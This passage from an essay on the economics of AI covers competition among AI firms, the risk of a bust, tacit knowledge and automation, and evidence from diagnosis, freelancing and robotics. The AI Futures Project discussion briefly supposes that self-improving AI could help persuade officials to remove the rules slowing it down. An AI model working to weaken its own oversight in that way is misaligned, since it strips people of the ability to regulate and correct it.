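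Nvidia's position is not permanent either. AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take some of its business, and high profits give them a strong reason to keep trying. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% between October 6 and November 20. But Nvidia's chief executive resigned during that time, so the fall is only weak evidence that investors expect its margins to shrink.

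Cloud companies have so far put in more money than they have taken out. West (2026) told the US Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects this year. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the European Central Bank found most of the big American cloud companies now spend more cash than their businesses generate. But the assets they are buying could earn a great deal later, especially where new supply is slow to arrive. Akimitsu notes that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid, which makes a data centre that already has electricity more valuable.

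Application companies would benefit from cheap models if they could choose freely among them. The economist Brad DeLong thinks language models will most likely become interchangeable, and many small uses of them could then do considerable good. But model developers also sell applications, and a developer with its own coding assistant can give that assistant the newest model first or charge rival companies more for access. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, argue that control of the models will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies build the applications that matter.

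In the best case for the competition argument, every layer is competitive and the gains reach consumers as lower prices. This would substantially benefit anyone who still has an income.

### How a bust could reduce competition

Competition in AI has depended on investors willing to fund losses. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganized bankrupt American railways and combined many of them into larger systems, which left fewer people in control of track that was still useful.

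Some AI companies could survive a crash much better than others. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, but has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at its recent rate. OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter and would be in trouble much sooner if investors stopped funding it. Google and Microsoft could rely on their other profitable businesses. The most likely buyers of a failing developer would therefore be companies that already own much of the world's AI computing power.

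Croucher is more hopeful and thinks a fall in share prices could force the industry to be more disciplined while the technology thrives. A bust could also help new entrants, who could buy the failed companies' computers cheaply. That advantage wouldn't last as long as it did for railways, though, because chips become outdated within a few years, while track can last for decades.

Governments might try to prevent the crash instead. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges them to prepare now to refuse bailout requests. A bailout might keep more developers in business, but taxpayers would be protecting the people who already control those companies.

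### Thin margins and great power

Goldstein and Salib concede that the AI companies in their scenario could be "immensely powerful" even with tiny profit margins. Each would have about fourteen times Amazon's current revenue, and people throughout the economy would depend on its models. A company that spent 0.1% of that revenue on politics would spend $10 billion a year, about 26 times what billionaires spent to defeat California's wealth tax.

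Control of a company can be separate from a right to its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally but no right to profit. A company that the seven co-founders organized holds this share. A separate trust, whose shares also carry no right to profit, can choose most of the board. Competition could make Anthropic's ordinary shares almost worthless without reducing the votes held by the founders or the trust.

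Competition does restrain some uses of that control. Customers who discover that a model gives biased advice can switch to another, and a government that depends on one supplier can sign a contract with a second. These protections are valuable, but four companies are still very few, and switching suppliers doesn't restrain what a company does with its own models in private. Rivals may also agree on matters that affect them all, such as opposing a tax on AI.

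Intense competition can also create dangers. Vipra and Korinek note that it may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. It also encourages each developer to use AI to speed up its own research, creating a feedback loop that could give one company a lead its rivals couldn't close. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this loop.

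### What governments could do about market power

Utility-style regulation would treat a leading AI company like an electricity supplier. The government would let it dominate the market but would control its prices and quality. Vipra and Korinek favour rules of this kind for the most advanced models, along with safety standards and equal access for customers. Goldstein and Salib think this approach would be a disaster. Regulators would have to decide in advance what a better model should look like, even though leading researchers disagree about how to build one. Such rules also tend to outlast the monopolies that justified them.

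Their objection is convincing against price controls, especially while one of the two largest sellers is losing money. It is much less convincing against a rule requiring developers to offer rival applications the same model on the same terms as their own applications. A regulator could enforce that rule without predicting how AI will develop, and it would protect competition where developers have the clearest reason to restrict it.

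A public option is a model that the government builds or pays for, so that people don't depend entirely on private companies. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would add much, except for goals that companies are unlikely to pursue, because a government laboratory would have to compete for scarce chips and for researchers who have reportedly received offers of $100 million. A public laboratory could reasonably aim to stay a year behind the frontier, which would cost about an eighth as much as keeping up with it, on the trends above. The laboratory would give the public an alternative supplier, but it would also give whoever ran the government a capable model of their own.

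People who supply training data could instead bargain for payment as a group. This would work only if developers needed what the group could withhold. Ordinary conversations give the group little leverage if Goldstein and Salib are right about reinforcement learning, but skilled work may give it more. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI system learning an electrician's job by directing a person through a video link, and ask which should pay the other. Individual electricians who refused to take part would change little, but a union covering most electricians might secure a good price, at least until the system had learned the job.

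Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperative governance that would share an AI company's profits among its users. OpenAI currently has no profits to share, and Goldstein and Salib argue that taking money out of research would slow progress. They prefer to distribute the gains through ordinary taxes, which could also reach the profits of chip makers and power companies.

They advise doing nothing about market power itself for now. They rely on the finding by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from a success. An AI developer that leads for a few months before others catch up is close to that position. As long as leaders keep changing and margins stay modest, this is a good reason not to regulate prices.

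A bust is a poor reason to approve mergers. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma wants governments to use competition law rather than take stakes in AI companies. They could begin with deals that join different layers of the industry, such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. American competition law can do little about foreign chokepoints like ASML, for which Akimitsu recommends investment in new capacity. But American authorities can review what American companies buy, and blocking a merger during a bust is much easier than separating the companies ten years later.

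## The argument that people will keep tasks AI cannot do

People with no income would gain little from cheap AI. Many economists expect most people to keep an income, because they think there will still be work that AI cannot do and that employers will pay well for it. If they are right, people would also keep some power, because workers who are needed and cannot be replaced can ask for better terms, go on strike or refuse an order.

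Doing a necessary job isn't enough to give people this power. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. No machine could do their work, but supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike could do enough of it, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers. Being irreplaceable also gives workers little power if people can do without what they provide. A singer may earn a fortune from audiences who want a human performer, but a strike by singers wouldn't stop a government from collecting taxes or moving troops. So the tasks people keep will protect their influence only if the economy or the state depends on them and few other people can take them over.

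### Knowledge that is hard to collect or put into words

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner could never run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. The shipper could tell a planner which ship has room today, but by the time the planner had gathered millions of such facts, many would be out of date.

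The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it, so others can't get that knowledge by asking them.

AI could overcome Hayek's obstacle without overcoming Polanyi's. A system that read every message, invoice and sensor in a company in real time could identify which ships had room, even without tacit knowledge. Whoever controlled it would depend less on local managers and traders. This would weaken Hayek's argument, which has long been a reason to think that central control of an economy must work badly.

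David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought Polanyi into the debate about automation with *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating what people do without knowing how they do it. Programmers had to spell out every step a computer should take, so computers took over work that people could describe exactly, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. They did not take over the work of managers and professionals, who rely on judgement and persuasion, or of cleaners, cooks and carers, who have to move around unpredictable places and respond to other people. Many of the jobs computers took over had paid middling wages, which helped to explain why American employment had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale while the middle shrank.

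### Secrets, bodies and communities

Tacit knowledge can be hard for machines to acquire for several reasons, some of which will last longer than others. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes knowledge that people leave unspoken, knowledge in the body and knowledge that a community holds.

People often leave knowledge unspoken because they want to keep it secret or because it hasn't occurred to them that anyone needs telling. In the early 1970s Collins studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser and found that nobody had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. A patient observer could write this kind of knowledge down, so it need not stay out of a machine's reach.

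Bodily knowledge is the kind a cyclist uses to balance. A cyclist couldn't apply a formula for balancing quickly enough, but a robot with fast processors could. Collins therefore attributes the cyclist's difficulty to limits of human bodies and brains, which need not apply to machines.

Riding through traffic also takes knowledge that a community holds, such as when drivers will give way and what a glance or a wave means. It varies from city to city and changes as habits change, and people pick it up by living there. Collins expects machines to have most trouble with this kind of knowledge, because nobody knows how to make a machine a full member of a society. Language was one of his main examples, so today's chatbots are a difficulty for his view, because they write fluently after learning mostly from text, without having lived among people.

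In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, the economist Pedro Serôdio draws a simpler distinction, between knowledge that isn't worth the cost of writing down and knowledge that nobody could write down. His examples include Chartreuse, a liqueur that French monks make from 130 plants. Only two monks know the full recipe at any time. In 1903 the French government expelled the order and seized its distillery, and a commercial firm tried to copy the drink by chemical analysis. Customers rejected the copy, and the monks went on making the original in Spain.

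The monks' knowledge gave them a strong position even against a state that had taken their property. But a recipe that two people can pass on is a secret, the least durable of Collins's three kinds. Serôdio's example of chip factories is better. When a company opens a new factory with the same machines and written procedures as an old one, the share of usable chips can be tens of percentage points lower at first. Experienced engineers can, for instance, recognize a source of contamination from the pattern of defects it causes, and a new team has to develop this ability for itself.

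No single engineer holds all of this knowledge, so a competitor can't get it by hiring one of them. An engineer who resigns takes only a fragment, while the company that employs the whole team has something valuable to sell. Tacit knowledge can therefore strengthen an employer more than its workers, unless the workers bargain together.

### Learning from examples instead of rules

Autor's explanation of the past concerned computers that followed explicit rules. In machine learning, developers instead show a system many examples, and it adjusts itself until its answers fit them, so nobody has to explain how to do the task. Computers learned to recognize faces this way, although people still can't say how they do it themselves.

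Autor's 2014 paper already discussed machine learning as a way around Polanyi's paradox, though he was unsure how far it would go. He also pointed out that engineers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. On an assembly line, every part arrives in the same position, so a robot doesn't need a mechanic's feel for where things are.

Michael Piore, also an economist at MIT, goes further in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, a paper first prepared for a 2019 conference. He suggests that machines may acquire tacit knowledge more easily than formal knowledge. Machine learning compares a new problem with a vast number of solved ones, without any theory of why the solutions work. The few researchers who have tried to model tacit knowledge assume that the brain does much the same. Piore calls Autor's conclusion that people will keep an advantage in tasks that need tacit knowledge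 premature, but he doesn't say it was wrong.

Piore's conjecture is convincing where skilled work leaves a record. A cardiologist may be unable to explain how a murmur reveals a faulty valve, but a machine could learn the connection from thousands of recordings paired with later diagnoses. Serôdio accepts that statistical systems can sometimes do this, but points out that earlier diagnostic systems, such as MYCIN in the 1970s and IBM's Watson for Oncology in the 2010s, failed to match experienced doctors in many complex cases. These failures are weak evidence about current AI, because MYCIN followed hand-written rules and both systems are older than today's language models. Skills that leave no record are harder for a machine to learn, at least until someone starts recording the work, for example with cameras.

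Piore also doubts the practice of dividing jobs into tasks and asking which ones a machine could do. In the factories he studied, engineers installed new equipment and gradually handed it over to operators with less formal training. The operators came to understand it in their own way, struggled to put what they did into words, and often altered it to suit themselves. The handover produced knowledge that nobody had before. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, productivity rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years without any new investment.

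If Piore is right, a list of tasks understates what people contribute, and a company that automated every item on the list might stop improving. But the same observation shows how people could lose their advantage. Piore cites Matthew Beane's research on surgeons, who learn by watching, then assisting, then taking over. Surgical robots disrupted this sequence. If AI does the junior work in a profession, its senior members will be hard to replace for a while, but few people will be learning to succeed them.

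### Tasks that stay human for other reasons

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better than they could. A 2025 article in the British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

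One hospital's hiring is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain why the radiologists are still employed. Reading scans may have been only part of their job, faster reading may have led doctors to order more scans, or the hospital may have wanted a person to take responsibility for each diagnosis. A better model would threaten the radiologists' jobs in some of these cases but not in others.

Some tasks are hard to train AI to do because the results are hard to check. A developer can test software in seconds and use the outcome to train a model. But it may take years to find out whether a head teacher hired the right staff, and nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done. Other tasks, such as negotiating the end of a war, happen so rarely that there are few examples to learn from.

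Mistakes can also do too much harm for a machine to learn by trial and error, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They conclude that the real limit is how much AI learns from each example, and they expect this to improve.

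The comparison makes the teenager seem to learn faster than they do, because it leaves out the sixteen years they have already spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. Still, it shows that two decades of testing isn't always necessary. Learning more from each example would also help AI with rare tasks, but it wouldn't help much where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

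Physical dexterity is a different kind of obstacle to automation. According to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined how people walk and grasp things over millions of years, but it did not select for skill at chess. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings and caring for confused dementia patients at night for decades. Society can't easily do without this work, so electricians and care workers may keep more bargaining power than many lawyers.

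The law can also reserve tasks for humans. A hospital may want a doctor to approve a treatment so that somebody is accountable if it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor count malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices among the limits on careless use of AI. Legal requirements stay in force as AI improves, unless a legislature removes them. A judge whose job is safe only because the law requires a human judge therefore has little protection against a government that wants to change the law.

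Distrust of AI can fade with experience. Patients who refuse an AI diagnosis today may accept one after seeing it work for their friends. A preference for having a person do the work should last longer, because better machines wouldn't satisfy it, and Imas's experiments with art prints suggest that such a preference exists. But it mostly protects work like performing and hospitality, which gives people an income but little power over a government.

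### How one slow task limits all the others

Suppose a consultant needs 100 hours to write a report, 90 of them for analysis and 10 for interviewing people who will talk only to a human. If AI does the analysis instantly and for free, the consultant can finish ten reports in the time one used to take. Further improvements in the AI won't raise that number, because each report still needs 10 hours of interviews.

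If AI fully automates a share *a* of the hours in a job, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *a*). Automating the first 90 hours of a 100-hour job can multiply output by up to ten, and automating nine of the remaining ten can multiply it by up to ten again. AI could therefore be excellent at most of a job for years but make only a moderate difference, then make an enormous difference when it learned the rest.

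Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They measure this by an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which is a different number from the elasticity between capital and labour. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *a* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, then

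output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, because software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These results are very sensitive to σ, and if it were 0.75, unlimited free cognitive work would more than triple output.

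The history of computers is one reason to believe that σ is low. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on it even as they used far more. The same could happen to AI, and then the money would go to whoever supplied whatever was still scarce.

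Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87% of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened. The estimate depends on how many tasks businesses automated in each period, which they got by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's figure for the rate of automation was twice the true rate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

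In their model, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists' forecasts are so much lower than AI researchers'.

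Both versions base their pace of automation on past machines, each of which did a narrow range of things. A combine harvester, for example, did nothing to automate typing. If one AI system can learn many kinds of work, several weak links could be automated at once instead of one at a time, and the history of earlier machines would not show how quickly that would happen. The model is therefore better evidence that the last tasks left to people matter than it is about when AI will take them over.

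### When a bottleneck raises wages

A bottleneck task limits total output however well people or machines do everything else. The people who do it should be able to charge a lot, but this depends on what happens to everyone who has lost other work. Jones and Tonetti leave that question out of their calculation for cognitive work by assuming that nothing else changes. In the consultant example, by contrast, the freed hours went into more interviews.

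Suppose income starts equally divided among people who do cognitive work, people who do other work, and owners of capital, and that both groups of workers earn the same pay. AI then makes cognitive work free and unlimited, while the amount of capital stays the same. With σ at 0.3, the model gives these results, as multiples of the starting level.

| | Displaced workers find no other job | All displaced workers join the remaining jobs |
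|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Pay in the remaining jobs | 1.78 | 0.37 |
| Income of capital owners | 1.78 | 3.7 |

In the first case, electricians and nurses do very well and former office workers get nothing. In the second, twice as many people compete to do the remaining work with the same tools and buildings, and their pay falls by almost two thirds. The rise in pay disappears once about a third of the displaced workers have moved.

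The second column understates long-run wages, because such high returns would lead owners to invest in more equipment, which would push wages back up. It also takes years to train a nurse or an electrician. But the column still shows why having a task that AI can't do isn't enough to protect most workers. The controllers who went on strike in 1981 were replaced by other people, and millions of displaced office workers would make it easier to replace anyone whose job doesn't take long to learn. Licensing rules and strong unions would keep pay high for those already in the remaining jobs by keeping others out.

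High pay also gives employers a reason to automate the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a business automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. A machine that costs $150,000 a year isn't worth buying to replace a worker who earns $60,000, but it is worth buying if scarcity pushes that worker's pay to $200,000. Only tasks that machines can't do at any reasonable price are safe from automation.

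The very long-run outcome depends on whether there are tasks that AI can never do. In the model, if a few per cent of tasks stay human for ever, the capital share eventually falls to zero. Machines make everything else so abundant that almost all income goes to people for the work that is left, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at that work. If machines can eventually do every task, the capital share rises to 100%, as Trammell and Patel predict. It can also stay at a little over a third if machines keep taking over more of the remaining tasks without ever doing all of them.

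The disagreement about whether workers or owners will end up with nearly all income can depend on whether AI can do the last few per cent of tasks. Growth figures won't settle it soon, because the three futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years when Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern. Even if AI could do every task, wages would not necessarily vanish. In Restrepo's model, they stay positive but can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker.

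Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its dangers, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. This is why a strike is effective when few people can do a necessary job. But an AI system superhuman only at software could also break a link, for example by attacking the financial system. Whoever controlled that system could threaten an economy long before they had the machines to run one.

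### AI as a normal technology

People may also keep their work for a long time because organizations are slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings, machines and workers around many small motors.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of AI into four stages, each with its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the first three with language models, code editors built on those models, and individuals who use such tools to make simple apps. The last stage is adaptation, when organizations and laws change to fit. A developer can release a better model to millions of people overnight, but this speeds up only the early stages. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive,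 sees the same pattern in the general-purpose technologies of the past two centuries.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they still expect it to change work profoundly, and they think more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising it. This would help keep power dispersed, because an organization would still need many people who could notice an improper instruction and refuse to pass it on. They also think most of the obstacles to adopting AI lie outside the technology, in regulation, liability and working habits, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

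Their evidence about use is older and more mixed. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites another study from about the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, and both results predate the systems doctors can use now.

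Spending on AI is a more current guide. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $26.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 billion a year at that rate. That is 0.2% of the roughly $50 trillion the world spends each year on human labour. Even allowing for other developers, and for AI costing much less than the people it replaces, this fits the claim that most work has hardly changed. But both companies' revenue had grown by nearly half in three months, which would be unexpected if adoption were going to take decades.

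The AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. In 2025 it expected AI to begin improving itself repeatedly within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. It also objects that they judge the speed of adoption by the most cautious users. Hospitals and courts may take decades to approve a tool officially, while their staff consult a chatbot on their own. The project expects the most aggressive adopters, above all AI companies, governments and armies, to set the pace. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. The project thinks that if these models help produce far more capable successors, AI could even help persuade officials to remove rules that were slowing it down.

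*ai is not normal technology* (2026) makes a more limited objection. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. A slow start fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it also fits the consultant's job, in which AI makes only a moderate difference until it learns the last few hours of work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

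The argument is strong for hospitals, schools and most businesses, where someone has to redesign the work and answer for mistakes. It is weaker for the organizations that matter most to political power. Armies under pressure from rivals, and rulers who want obedient officials, have strong reasons to automate quickly, as the Emirati government already plans to do. Millions of people could still have secure jobs in hospitals and on building sites after their government stopped needing many people to carry out its orders. Those workers could still threaten to strike, which would give them leverage as long as the government needed what they produced.

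## Can AI acquire tacit knowledge?

Nurses and electricians will keep that leverage only as long as machines can't learn their work. Much of what they know is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it some other way. There is now direct evidence on how far AI can do this, but that evidence is much better for office work than for work done by hand.

### What people predicted computers could not do

Levy and Murnane (2004) thought computers would take over only the work that people could reduce to rules. In *The New Division of Labor*, they recounted how a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964 that computers would probably soon cause mass unemployment. When the book came out forty years later, most Americans who wanted a job still had one. The journalist John Naughton describes Levy and Murnane's reasoning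 in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. A bank can turn a mortgage decision into a rule based on a credit score, but a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to make sense of many sights and sounds, and nobody could say what rules the driver follows.

The prediction looked safe at the time. In March 2004, the best vehicle in a US military race for driverless vehicles covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. By late 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in American cities. Its cars routinely make left turns across traffic. They still operate only in areas the company has mapped, and they can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations.

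Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules of driving, but they did not foresee that engineers could train software on recordings of traffic instead. Waymo's success is also evidence against Collins's prediction that machines would have the most trouble with knowledge that a community holds, such as when other drivers will give way.

In a 2003 paper with David Autor, Levy and Murnane saw little prospect of computers driving trucks or cleaning buildings. They expected computers to help people diagnose illness and form and test hypotheses, but not to replace them. MIT News summed up the message of their book in the headline "Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write".

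| Task | Why it seemed to need a person | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | Too much to see and hear to reduce to rules | Driverless taxis do it every day in several cities |
| Diagnosing illness | It rests on judgement built up over years | AI outperforms generalist doctors on written cases |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | Nobody has a procedure for good ideas | AI has solved open research problems |
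| Cleaning and tidying | Every room is different, and hands are hard to copy | Robots do some of it, but people do nearly all |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics.

Predictions that machines would soon replace people have been no more accurate. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne judged that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, more Americans had jobs than in 2013. Hinton made the same kind of mistake about radiologists. It is therefore unwise to assume that machines can't do a task because nobody can explain how to do it, or that a job will disappear once a machine can do its best-known task.

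### What a chatbot learned from the best support agents

The best-known study of AI spreading tacit knowledge at work is *Generative AI at Work*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond first released in 2023. They studied 5,179 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat. The agents' employer, a software company, gave them an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting.

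The assistant was a language model that its developer had trained further on the company's past chats. The training data included each chat's outcome and whether the agent was one of the company's best. During new chats, the assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, change or ignore.

With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did about as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, notes that agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit.

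Weaker agents began to write more like the best agents, as we would expect if the assistant was passing on the best agents' habits. Some of their improvement lasted when the software broke down, so they had learned something and were not just copying suggestions. The best agents had never written a manual explaining what they did. The model found patterns in their chats that were associated with good results.

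The three researchers call this evidence suggestive. Many of the agents worked in the Philippines and served American customers, so part of the gain could have come from more fluent English, which would also help weaker agents most and make them sound more like the best ones.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern, but also found that the best agents did worse with an AI assistant. The assistant cut response times by about 12% among the agents who had previously performed worst. Among the top fifth, response times rose by about 9%, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. These top agents may have been handling more chats at once, but the result also fits the idea that the assistant had learned what good agents usually do without learning when the best ones do something else.

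Tacit knowledge is also unusually easy to collect in customer support, because thousands of people do the same job, everything they say is already in text, and the company quickly learns whether each problem was solved. Few of these things are true of a head teacher's job.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. The agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept their work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

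In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many of the failed attempts were incomplete or included files that wouldn't open. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about a hundred projects. It reported about 21%, roughly half that score, for two models released around the same time, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Designers can rarely explain why one logo looks better than another, yet AI now satisfies the judges on a large share of such work. Anyone who thought in 2025 that taste and craft would resist automation for decades should now be much less confident.

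But the index leaves out a good deal of what freelancers know. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team. In the remaining projects, the client had already turned a vague wish into a written brief, so the index can't measure skill at working out what a client wants. A good architect often discovers that clients who ask for a bigger kitchen really want somewhere to sit together, and may find this out only by noticing that the clients keep drifting back to the same corner of the house.

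A client also can't dismiss 41% of its freelancers just because AI has a 41% success rate. Someone has to judge which results are good enough, and in many fields that takes nearly as much skill as doing the work. Human checking therefore remains a bottleneck until failures become rare or obvious.

### Medical diagnosis

Doctors' knowledge is a harder case because so much of it comes from examining patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, choose tests, and revise their theories as results come in. Most earlier medical AI received all the information at once, so it didn't need the skill of knowing what to look for.

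Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system solved 83% of very hard cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. 박's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) adds that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of the hard cases. Access to books and web searches therefore raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points but still left them 47 points behind the system.

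The Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. They took no part in the comparison, which gave the AI an advantage. The report also attributes much of the improvement to stronger general-purpose models and a smaller amount to Microsoft's panel method. This means that diagnosis is improving as a by-product of general progress in AI, without anyone having to collect doctors' knowledge one specialty at a time.

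The bigger omission is that the patients were simulated. The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a doctor had already examined each patient and put the findings into words. A language model can easily use the finding "the abdomen is rigid", but somebody had to press on the abdomen and know what rigid feels like. The test also could not measure what a family doctor learns over twenty years, such as that a particular patient never complains and so must be very ill to have come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer that.

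Experienced nurses can sense that a patient is about to get worse, and one hospital warning system has made use of that knowledge. Worried nurses check a patient more often and write more notes, even before they can say what is wrong. Sarah Rossetti and her colleagues built the system, called CONCERN, to detect those changes in the records and alert the whole team. In a randomized trial of more than 60,000 hospital stays, published in 2025, patients whose teams used it had about a 36% lower risk of dying.

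CONCERN uses nurses' tacit knowledge without acquiring it. It detects when a nurse is worried, so it wouldn't work on a ward without nurses. Such software makes experienced staff more valuable, at least until cameras and sensors can pick up whatever the nurses notice.

### Robots and laboratory work

In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Talamàs (2026) expects AI to automate both office and manual work that nobody can specify exactly. The evidence so far is much stronger for office work.

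Robots have improved, though. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes, and run an espresso machine for most of a day. People demonstrated each task by steering the robot remotely, then corrected its mistakes. The robot improved further through practice, which more than doubled the work it finished in an hour on some of the hardest tasks. A year later, Anthropic described "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" with its latest models, which had also designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

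None of this is close to an electrician's work in an old house. The robots repeat a modest number of tasks, and dropping a shirt does no harm, whereas a badly connected wire can start a fire. Designing a circuit also takes a different skill from soldering one.

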